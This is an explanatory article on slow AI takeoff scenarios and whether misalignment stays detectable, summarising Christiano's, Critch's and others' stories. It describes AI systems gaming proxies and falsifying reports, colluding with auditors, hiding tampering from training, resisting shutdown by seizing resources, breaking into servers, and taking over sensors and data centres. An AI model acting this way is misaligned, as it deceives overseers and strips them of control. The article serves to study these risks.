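# Slow-takeoff stories in which AI misalignment stays detectable for years

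## What takeoff speed and warning shots mean

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) risk, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. Researchers who worry about people losing control of AI during takeoff have told two broad kinds of story. In one, companies put AI to work throughout the economy over a period of years. The systems misbehave in small ways, and people notice and repair each fault but still lose control. In the other, capability jumps so quickly that there is hardly anything to notice beforehand. The practical question is whether years of visible misbehavior before AI becomes dangerous would help people keep control.

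A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives one reason to think so. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get a chatbot past its restrictions, and developers fix each one in the next version. Developers could continue this way under a slow takeoff, but under a fast one they might have to find every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a repair was ready. How well this approach works depends on the quality of the repairs, which in turn depends on the kind of fault.

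### Misalignment and its kinds

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. An AI assistant that is asked to fix a bug and instead deletes the test that exposes it is a small-scale example. An assistant that tries to fix the bug and fails isn't misaligned, just not good enough at programming.

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing an objective, which is in effect a score, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. An automatic process then adjusts the system repeatedly until it scores well. Much of what people want is hard to score directly, so developers use a measurable stand-in, or proxy, such as reported crime for actual crime. A system that advises a police force and is scored on lowering reported crime can score well by making crimes tedious to report. This is outer misalignment, in which the training objective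 itself rewards something other than what people want.

A good score doesn't show that a system has the intended goal either, because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. For example, a delivery robot might earn points for reaching the mail room in practice buildings where the mail room always has a red door. If it learned to look for red doors instead, it would still get full marks, but in a new building it could take the post to a fire exit with a red door. Researchers call it inner misalignment when a system acquires a goal different from the objective it was trained on.

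Researchers worry about misalignment that is hard to see. Because power is useful for many different goals, a capable system with almost any long-range goal may show influence-seeking, which is behaviour that gains or keeps power as a means to other goals. While such a system is weak, it does best by obeying, since misbehaving would only get it shut down or retrained. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it no longer has that reason to obey. Writers on the subject call it a treacherous turn when a system behaves well while weak and then turns on people. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange between two researchers with opposed views of takeoff, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the switch with numbers. An AI able to conceal 95 percent of what its actions mean would take no forbidden actions, because its operators would catch it, but an AI able to conceal everything would strike.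 A small gain in ability would then completely change the system's conduct, and its earlier good conduct would be no evidence of good goals.

A warning shot, as used here, is a small or medium-sized accident caused by misalignment that shows a larger one is possible. In July 2026, for example, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without doing major damage. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, describes the event in these terms. Some writers use the phrase more loosely. An essay in the newsletter *The Option Space* applies it to any event that makes extreme future risks salient to policymakers and the public. By that definition, a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help would count, though it would reveal little about whether AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The difference has practical consequences. *Will there be warning shots?*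 (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AI companies could respond to such an attack by asking for permission to build a defensive AI faster.

### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

Takeoff speed is how long a takeoff lasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A slow takeoff now usually means one spread over years, with AI widely deployed and economically important before the most powerful systems exist. In a fast takeoff, which lasts days to months, one system jumps ahead and earlier ones matter little by comparison. Bostrom would have called many of these slow takeoffs moderate, and they would not feel slow to people living through them.

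Estimates of how long takeoff will last are of limited use without agreement on when it starts and ends. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that both of the usual endpoints, human-level AI and superintelligence, are hard to define, and prefers to measure takeoff by AI's effects on the outside world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the best-known test of this kind in February 2018. As quoted by Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, the test defines takeoff as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise precede a two-year doubling, and so on.

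An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows by 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, a more familiar pace, doubling takes about 23 years. The test is therefore whether the world goes through a period of extraordinary growth before a period of far faster growth. The four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling starts, or the test rules nothing out. If output doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending on the same date, provided it was not shrinking before.

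Kokotajlo also searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for cases in which the economy had already failed a similar test, by doubling in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many. There were only two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records for that period are sparse. So a fast takeoff by Christiano's standard would be very unusual but not without precedent, though it is unclear how much reassurance two such old cases should provide.

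Some people, including Yudkowsky, reject economic growth as a measure of takeoff speed. He expects AI to fail Christiano's test without a visible surge in output first. In their exchange, he described a world economy that keeps growing at around 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies. In his view, regulation and reluctance will keep AI from transforming the economy until some system is powerful enough to go around them. If he is right, growth figures would give no warning of the point of no return, after which people can no longer regain control.

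Cotra measures takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while the physical world looks much as before, and centuries' worth of inventions follow almost at once. On the slow view, AI must also automate physical work, including chip-making, before progress becomes self-reinforcing, so the signs appear earlier and the change takes years. Cotra suspects that many people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all.

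### Smooth progress can still be quick

The words "slow" and "fast" blur the difference between whether AI capabilities improve steadily or in sudden leaps and how much calendar time takeoff takes. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complains that people hear "slow takeoff" and assume they have longer to prepare. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", and suspects that smooth takeoffs would on average be quicker. In a smooth takeoff, useful AI helps to build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one, AI contributes little to its own development until shortly before the end.

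Some arithmetic in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the point concrete. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Hold human output at 100, and the six years around the first one-year doubling look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
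|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and ordinary growth in the human part completes the doubling. The one-year doubling comes only afterwards, so this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. AI output triples every year throughout, with no sudden jump. Yet an economist would see nothing unusual in year 1, and four years later the world economy has almost quadrupled.

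Continuous progress doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. In Tom Davidson's model, introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, capabilities rise continuously with computing power and better algorithms, and the length of the takeoff is calculated rather than assumed. Even people who expect a fast takeoff can accept that progress is continuous. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago, which was preceded an hour earlier by a reactor that almost could. Safety depends on how many months or years people have with systems that are capable enough to reveal the problem but still weak enough to stop.

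### From a failure to an effective response

The detection window is the time between the first noticed misbehaviour and the point where misbehaviour can no longer be noticed or stopped. A long window helps only if people use it. For a warning to be useful, a failure has to happen, someone has to notice it, people have to work out its cause, and those with power have to act while there is still time for the action to matter.

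In a hypothetical case, a railway hands its maintenance schedule to an AI system and rewards it for keeping the number of open faults low. The system learns that marking a fault as repaired lowers the number just as well as repairing it. A goods train then derails at low speed, and nobody is hurt. This should be an ideal warning, because it comes early and does little harm.

With a more capable system that had goals of its own, the derailment might never have happened. If the system could tell when inspectors were comparing its records with the track, it would have kept honest records for as long as they could catch false ones. The railway would then have had a year without problems and learned nothing about the system's goals.

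An AI-caused disaster may also fail as a warning because people blame something else. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis of the conditions for a successful warning, treats this as a serious obstacle, since people must believe that AI was involved, and that may be very hard to establish for some disasters, especially pandemics. According to the analysis, the event should also be sudden and surprising. Ten small incidents over ten years could do less to change minds than one large one, since people get used to them. This is a problem for the view that a slow takeoff would help by supplying many small warnings.

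Suppose the inspectors do find the false entries. The engineers retrain the system until its records match the track wherever inspectors look, but this treats only the symptom, and the false entries continue on the branch lines. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts this sort of repair with NASA's response to the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and rebuilt the spacecraft to fix these faults. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. The supplement argues that AI developers cannot trace a fault in this way and instead retrain until the bad behaviour is rare. How much this matters depends on patchability (some writers call it "hackability"), the extent to which case-by-case fixes are enough to align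 AI. If patchability is high, the railway's engineers can keep correcting false entries as they are found and will eventually finish.

Understanding the cause is no use unless it reaches the people who can act on it. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, interviewed in IST's *Q&A: An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"*, propose tracking warnings systematically and bringing them to policymakers before the point of no return. Policymakers may still do nothing. The railway's directors could read a clear report and keep the system running because it saves a lot of money and rival lines use the same one. This is competitive pressure, the commercial or military incentive to keep deploying AI despite known danger. Governments do sometimes act quickly. Within months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, they agreed treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and assisting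 one another. The response since COVID-19 has been much weaker. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that the pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and that societies have since done surprisingly little to protect themselves from the next one.

Finally, even if every earlier step goes well, the government's order to remove the system might come too late. The government might issue it only to learn that the last people at the railway who could schedule repairs by hand retired years ago and that the same system now runs the signals.

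People who study these risks disagree about whether early warnings are likely to lead people to fix misalignment. Christiano's stories, beginning with "What failure looks like", describe a gradual loss of control in which people notice failures and patch them without fixing the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI able to defeat humanity would give no warning, and that any earlier accident would come from a much weaker system and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* represents a more hopeful camp, which holds that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer and that people can get through it safely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

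## Christiano's stories of failures that are noticed and patched

Paul Christiano has written two versions of his story of a gradual loss of control. In part I of *What failure looks like*, an essay he posted in March 2019, AI gets ever better at achieving what people can measure, at the expense of what they can't. In part II, some AI systems behave well only because it gains them influence, and eventually they act together against people. *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, from 2021, describes people repairing failures until nobody can check whether the repairs have worked.

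Christiano was describing what might happen if people failed to solve alignment, but in a comment on the 2019 essay he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The stories are still a challenge to anyone who expects years of visible failures to be enough warning, because the people in them have those years and use them, but still fail to prevent catastrophe.

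### Getting what you measure

Part I begins with a voter, Bob. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep the ones that work, because the results are quick and easy to see. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether she would help create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is little use here, so somebody has to understand the question. Christiano sees the same gap between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

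Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it works by trial and error on an enormous scale. At present, people steer society largely by thinking and talking about the future they want. They could keep doing this as well as ever and still lose influence, as more decisions come from automated reasoning that people have selected because it scores well on measurable goals.

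Eventually, better scores no longer mean progress toward the real goals. Companies now profit most by manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Police forces make citizens feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have. Politicians who want to seem to be solving problems do best by making it harder for voters to see the problems.

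Christiano expects people to notice such abuses and, for a while, to overcome them by improving the proxies and banning particular tricks. For example, a city whose AI has made crimes tedious to report might survey a random sample of residents instead. If the system then sends officers to visit the people in the sample, the city can keep their names secret. Each repair improves the measure, but someone first has to understand how the system was gaming the old one.

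In time the systems become too complex for people to repair, so people hand that work to AI as well. They can't say exactly what a good repair is, so they have to develop the repairing AI by trial and error and score it on something measurable, perhaps the number of scandals that follow. This recreates the original problem in the AI that does the repairs. Anyone who then attempts a large reform meets resistance from millions of systems pursuing simple goals. Each system has its own incentive to work around a reform that would lower its score, so they can resist without conspiring.

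People may never agree that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses that they have, and demands reform without knowing what to reform. Well-informed people are unsure, because people do get richer for a while and AI's growing influence looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some reasonably ask whether the purposes AI systems serve are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A few countries may slow down sharply, but they soon fall behind economically and militarily.

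Several readers asked what was new in this. Zvi wondered whether it simply described current events. Tobias Baumann pointed out that organisations have always favoured what is easy to measure, and asked why powerful AI would make this worse when a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano agreed that AI in general needn't have this bias. His argument is about machine learning as developers now practise it. They try many things and do more of what works, so they need a way to measure what works.

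Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, challenged this argument in 2021 in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* and the exchange with Christiano that followed. Ngo wrote that someone could have given a similar warning a few centuries ago, that human muscle would lose out to machines. Christiano replied that physical power serves all long-term goals equally well, whereas automated reasoning may serve some much better than others. Ngo also doubted that the bias toward measurable goals would last. Developers can't easily train a system on tasks that take decades, so they would train it on short ones and rely on its understanding of the world to carry over. He saw little reason for such a system to stick to measurable goals. Christiano considered it an open empirical question how well training carries over. But a system could learn to plan further ahead without learning to pursue better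 goals. For example, one trained to keep customers reporting satisfaction for a month might plan to keep them reporting it for ten years.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, objected that a system that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid public outcries only by causing some. He thought people would have to catch and patch a crime-reducing AI many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and that after several major failures they would be slower to deploy such systems. This seems right for the early years, and Christiano's story allows for it. The objection is less reassuring about systems that can predict what people will notice, because they can avoid detection without failing first.

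People can detect the failures in part I as long as they can compare a proxy with the thing it stands for. For example, a survey can show that crime hasn't fallen even though reports of it have. Detection stops working when only AI can make the comparison and people can judge that AI only by another proxy. Scandals may still come to light after that, but nobody can tell how serious they are or whether the latest reform has helped.

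### Behaving well to gain influence

Part II starts from the fact that training selects systems for their scores, whatever their goals. In a later reply to a reader, Christiano gave the example of a capable system whose goal is to have many paperclips in the very long run. Such a system could work out that scoring well in training would help it get paperclips, so it would score well and training would keep it. Developers could end up with influence-seeking systems without rewarding them for seeking influence.

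Christiano didn't know how often influence-seeking would appear. He worried mainly because many different goals lead to it, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. He was reassured mainly because training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from influence-seeking. If its goal was still imperfect by then, though, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score just as well as a better grasp of the intended goal. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. The essay bases these judgements on reasoning about how training works and reports no experiments.

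Influence-seeking would be hard to remove once it appeared. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get responsibility. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking systems to an immune system, which works only while it has some advantage in knowledge over what it is fighting. When AI can outthink people, these efforts have to rely on AI too, and that AI comes from the same kind of training as the systems it is meant to suppress.

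Early on, influence-seeking systems look harmless. They make money for their owners and give sensible advice, so people consult them more widely. From time to time one fails badly. An automated company takes its investors' money and runs, or a law-enforcement system that people are trying to shut down starts seizing resources to defend itself. People generally understand what is happening, but they can't tell how many of the well-behaved systems would do the same if they had a better chance of succeeding, and relying less on AI would be expensive.

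Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from cooperating with existing institutions. The failure probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when society would first be too weak to recover. A few systems fail, which puts others in situations unlike those in their training, and those fail too. Frightened people make matters worse. The failure could also happen quietly, with generals finding one day that their orders have no effect and that they can't do anything about it.

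Detection therefore fails in part II for a different reason than in part I. People may have good measures of the systems' behavior, but as in any treacherous turn, the systems really do behave well until the crisis.

Ngo questioned this ending in the comments on the 2019 essay. He argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Society might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, he wrote, but this is unlikely because the leaders have no strong way of coordinating. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords at around the same time without much coordination. Ngo thought coordination looked difficult for systems as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

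In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that if a single system misbehaves, others will oppose it or alert people. But once the systems could take over by acting jointly, each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, as it does for people deciding whether to join a coup. They may all obey because each expects the rest to crush a rebel, or all rebel because each expects the rest to join in. A war could tip them from obedience to rebellion by making it harder for people to see and correct problems. It would take fewer rebels to start a joint takeover if one were easier to carry out.

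This explains how many systems could turn against people at once without coordinating. It doesn't fully answer a complaint from Ngo, who said after rereading the essay that he had become less confident in the scenario. His complaint is that the essay leaves unclear what the failing systems are doing, whether they would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, and what would stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

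### Why good repairs can remove the warnings

Christiano thought people might not act until they had a clear warning shot, because reducing society's dependence on AI would be expensive and the size of the danger is hard to establish. But he wrote that if people are good at catching small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all."

The argument depends on which failures can persuade people to make sacrifices. Small failures are easy to fix and forget, and the largest leave nobody able to respond. Medium-sized failures can persuade people because they are frightening but leave people in control. Some of these would have begun as small faults, so fixing small faults prevents some medium-sized accidents. This is ordinary good engineering, and it does harm only if the repair leaves the cause in place.

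A repair can also change what a system learns. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano described an AI system that manages a warehouse. Its developers train it on reports about how well deliveries are going, and it discovers that it can score well by falsifying them. The developers find out, correct the figures and add the incident to the training data as an example of very bad behaviour. The system might learn to leave the reports alone and concentrate on deliveries, or it might learn that if it ever falsifies them, it must stop anyone from adding the incident to the training data.

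Both lessons fit what the developers have shown the system. They can only penalise tampering they have discovered, so they can't give it examples showing that undiscovered tampering is bad too. In his talk, Christiano called this a risk of overfitting to the problems that people can correct. A system overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its examples instead of the general rule. He said he didn't know which lesson the system would learn from training.

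If a system does learn the second lesson, it would avoid escalating step by step from a falsified log to a seized data centre, because people would notice and correct the steps in between. The small failures would stop, and for years the system's record would look the same as if the repair had worked.

Someone in the audience asked whether AI might take over one country first, giving everyone else a warning. Christiano answered that it would depend on the systems' goals. A system that would be satisfied with controlling its own computer for thirty seconds would fail early and locally, and could provide excellent evidence. The most worrying response would be to train other systems not to do the same thing, because they might learn that if they were going to do something bad, it had to be bigger.

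He also doubted that people would respond to alarming behaviour. He said that if a language model threatened to murder a user's family to avoid a bad rating, he would love people to give up on language models, but he didn't expect them to. He thought failures outside the laboratory would probably be things like an AI wrecking a server for no obvious reason, and it takes some imagination to see how such failures could lead to a loss of control.

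Christiano still expected that, if the problem was real, researchers would find fairly clear signs of it in experiments beforehand. He told Filan that he wasn't persuaded by arguments that misalignment would be completely unobservable, since some misaligned systems might settle for something as modest as an island in the Caribbean. A reader of the 2019 essay who goes by niplav gave another reason to expect warnings. Systems that wait for one another risk missing their chance, so some would probably move too early, and people could then react. The warnings would disappear only if the systems were good at judging their chances or training weeded out the ones that weren't.

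### The factory that colludes with its auditors

The 2021 story gives the longest account of the cycle of measuring and patching. It opens in a boom, with AI running factories, warehouses and construction sites, deciding where to invest and designing drones for the armed forces. At first, people can follow what is going on. Soon they can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge AI by results, such as whether their savings are growing, whether customers like the products and whether American cities stay safe in war games.

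Then one of the factories colludes with the auditors who value its output. AI runs the factory and does the auditing, and the result is an excellent fourth-quarter report that corresponds to no actual revenue. When this later comes to light, the owner changes how the systems are scored. If anyone corrects an audit, the systems are scored on the corrected figures and receive a large penalty. They learn that a good report is only an early sign of success and that nothing must look suspicious the next year either.

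The owner's repair works, and people go on to build many more checks. They audit the auditors. If someone threatens an auditor, office cameras and email records will show it, and if someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others will catch it. Other failures in the story lead to similar repairs, but it gets harder to tell whether the repairs are working:

| Failure | Repair | How people know it works |
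|---|---|---|
| A factory and its auditors report false revenue | Score both on corrected figures, with a large penalty | They can compare the report with real revenue |
| In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and hide it by corrupting messages from there | Use satellites and other sources as well | The other sources show what happened to the city |
| Drones threaten to steal, kidnap and extort, and nobody can tell who is behind them | Add cameras and record-keeping that tie each attack to someone responsible | Cities are fairly safe, though nobody understands how the system works |
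| AI takes control of the sensors | None | They don't, because every report is good |

Christiano explained the cycle to Filan by comparing AI to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. Such an employee can still do a lot of good work. Suppose the manager holds weekly reviews and the employee fakes some numbers to pass one. The manager finds out a week later and announces that reviews will now count anything discovered within a month. An employee who can think a month ahead will stop faking numbers. That solves the manager's immediate problem, but the employee still cares only about reviews.

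Filan asked why anyone would do something so obviously inadequate. Christiano answered that it wouldn't look inadequate, because a longer review would have dealt with every failure anyone had seen. Any remaining failure would be slower or more elaborate than those. It would be hard to tell whether AI could do serious harm that stayed hidden for more than, say, five years, because there would be no past cases to settle the question. Critics might also have no clear remedy to propose. They could ask companies to give up valuable uses of AI, but each company could reply that somebody less careful would take its place.

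Meanwhile, the economy in the 2021 story becomes too complex for people to understand. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives can talk about their businesses only because AI assistants give them talking points. Everyone can see the danger, and for a time people could still shut it all down. They don't, because any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and because life is improving in every way they can measure.

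The watchdogs meant to warn people about brewing trouble fail gradually. At first they can explain why a particular change is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, people can no longer tell real dangers from invented ones. They can train one AI auditor that always reassures them and a more sceptical one that always reports a problem it can't demonstrate in terms they would understand. If they visit a factory and take it apart, they find machinery whose purpose they can't work out. To learn whether the factory makes ordinary goods or weapons, they would have to ask another AI, which they have trained to make sure that nothing ever causes trouble.

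At this point no independent check is left. More sensors wouldn't restore one, because AI designs and installs the sensors and people can judge them only by measures they already have. A better check has to start with a person who foresees a new kind of failure or recognises a real warning among false ones. People do this slowly, and by the end the automated world is changing far too quickly for them to keep up. Eventually AI systems seize the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with readings that always look good, and stop or kill anyone who might interfere.

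Christiano explained that each system in this story looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, and that controlling what people see is ultimately the surest way to get that judgement. No system needs a secret goal like making paperclips. The systems compete constantly, as the marketing AIs of rival burger chains would, but they all benefit if the reports are good.

One reader asked why an inspector AI couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the takeover before it happened. Christiano agreed that if AI could show people the danger in a way they understood, people would train some systems to do so. His ending therefore requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out the problem with it. The plan might depend on tiny machines or interacting software whose effects people couldn't predict. He said this was one of the main ways the story was gloomier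 than his usual expectations. When another reader suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international halt, he replied that this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster.

Christiano introduced the story with similar reservations. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought it somewhat unlikely that every system would keep pursuing a natural extension of its training objective. If some acquired unrelated goals instead, he thought the failure would usually come earlier, and adding or strengthening sensors would do much less to prevent it. He suspected that a real society might be in chaos long before this, with AI committing fraud everywhere and nobody able to fix it.

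### How much time the stories allow

The 2021 story describes a world that takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to runaway technological growth. This felt a little fast to Christiano, who guessed it would take 3 to 30 years, depending largely on where one draws the line for "kind of weird". He thought the story would be much scarier with a much faster takeoff. It would be significantly less scary with a much slower one, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

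In the Filan interview, Christiano expected one to five years to pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of this taking only a month.

The length of the takeoff limits how many times people can patch the system, because they can't penalize a harm until they discover it. If a fraud takes a year to come to light, a three-year takeoff allows at most three rounds of correction, and a five-year review could never be completed. People might train the system on simulations or older cases instead, but those are least likely to contain kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.

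The 2019 essay gives no dates, and part I reads like a long decline. Carl Shulman, another commenter, complained that it misled people about where the decline was heading. A Vox article had taken it to describe humans becoming irrelevant, without AI-controlled armies seizing power. Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about the end state and said part I was also misleading about timing. Part I describes the last period in which people could still have prevented disaster, which might seem short to an onlooker. He thought an AI takeover by force might follow about a year after things went badly wrong.

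In their 2021 exchange, Ngo asked Christiano why people couldn't use the years of decline to keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems with better ones. Christiano answered that people could keep working on alignment and still fail. The problem might be too difficult, or most of the money might go to irrelevant research. Serious investment might also begin only five to ten years before runaway growth. When people finally tried to replace the systems, they might find that they couldn't, and the slow decline would then end abruptly. If things did end in catastrophe, he thought it fairly likely that people wouldn't be organised enough even to put up a fight.

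Other commenters doubted that society would spend long in this condition. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected people to solve part I by default, since they could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Shulman considered the middle ground unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly all control. A commenter called SoerenMind cautioned that AI that is only somewhat aligned might go wrong when people ask it to solve alignment, so the plan would work best if people could check the answers, and in Christiano's stories they gradually lose the ability to do that.

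## Stories in which people see the danger and keep deploying

In Christiano's stories, people keep making repairs until they can no longer tell whether the repairs work. Other writers describe gradual catastrophes where better detection would hardly help, because people see the danger and deploy AI anyway. These stories depend more on how companies and governments respond to competition than on what AI can hide.

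### Competitive pressure in place of speed

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover and noticed that the slow ones need to include a reason why so many people spend years deploying systems that misbehave, even though they often see accidents along the way. Fast stories don't need one because nobody has time to respond. The usual reason is competitive pressure, since anyone who stops falls behind.

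Clarke and Martin found that these assumptions trade off. If competitive pressure is weak and people make sensible decisions, a disaster requires AI that is very capable and very hard to fix. If pressure is strong, less capable systems can cause one, because people give them the money, factories and weapons they would otherwise have to seize. Martin also considers a story less plausible if it requires many separate decisions to go wrong. Slow stories involve many decisions by different people over several years, so they are hard to believe unless something pushes those people in the same direction.

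### The Production Web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how competition could lead people to keep deploying AI even when they see the danger. His story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, even settling disputes between staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing. Eventually they form what Critch calls a "production web", which can operate without any outside companies. Within a few years most of the companies in it have no human workers.

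Each company in the web is roughly trying to maximise production in its industry. Its board members are worried, but they can't tell whether the company is serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, because the companies have switched to digital currencies and no longer leave a trail of bank payments. The public sees a flood of cheap goods, which makes it hard to take the companies to court, since competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Eventually everyone realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then people depend on them for basic needs and their facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

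Critch varies the story's details to show how little they matter. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments can't without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

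Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. A "robust agent-agnostic process" continues like this no matter who carries out each step. If competition is such a process, aligning or shutting down one company's AI won't stop it, because another company will take its place. Critch would also try to reduce the pressure to produce, though he says more work is needed to learn how much pressure is tolerable.

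One reader, who makes everyone they mentor study the essay, still doubted that businesses would always adopt whatever is most efficient, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. Another objection is that a company with well-aligned AI could also automate fully and trade in the same network just as efficiently. It isn't clear when such a company would start acting against its own shareholders. If so, competition explains why people automate so much, but the fatal ending still depends on misaligned AI.

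### Losing influence without any malfunction

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system disobeyed its operator. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they couldn't function without people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Once machines can do the same work better, that reason disappears. Decision-makers come under pressure to involve fewer people, and those who resist fall behind their competitors.

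People could see all of this happening, as machines replaced workers, wrote much of what people read and ran government offices. But an inspector looking for faulty systems would find none, because each system would be doing what its owner wanted. People would also struggle to use one institution to correct another. They might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing the state.

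Critics of this argument reply that people with faithful AI advisers could ask them which forms of government would leave humans powerless. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that in such stories feedback only makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their savings and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could similarly produce mass movements and political conflict before AI did much damage.

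This is a fair criticism of a story in which people barely resist. It applies less to the Production Web, where citizens do demand a shutdown and governments decide it would be too damaging. Jedlička acknowledges that his historical comparisons are mainly illustrative. They make it likely that the path would be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but they don't show that opposition would win.

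### How much pressure each story needs

Clarke and Martin ordered the slow stories by how far the systems' goals are from what people want. The table sets out their comparison.

| Story | What the systems pursue | Warning shots | Point of no return | Competitive pressure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part I | Fairly good proxies, such as reported crime | Few obvious disasters | Latest, with no clear moment | Fairly strong |
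| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Results that look good to people, judged by less complete measures | More frequent or more severe | Earlier | Somewhat stronger, unless AI progress is faster |
| Production Web | Maximum production | More again | Earlier again | Stronger again |
| *What failure looks like*, part II | Goals unrelated to the training objective | Often violent attempts to gain power | Earliest | Strong enough that people keep deploying after serious damage |

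Cruder objectives lead to more accidents because training discourages only the harm that lowers a system's score. If a chemical company scores its AI on output alone, poisoning a river doesn't lower the score. An AI with a crude objective can also escape human control sooner, because it only has to stop people from interfering. An AI that has to keep every survey and camera feed looking good must become very good at deception before it can take over. But the more alarming the accidents are, the harder it is to believe that people would keep deploying these systems, so the story needs stronger pressure to deploy.

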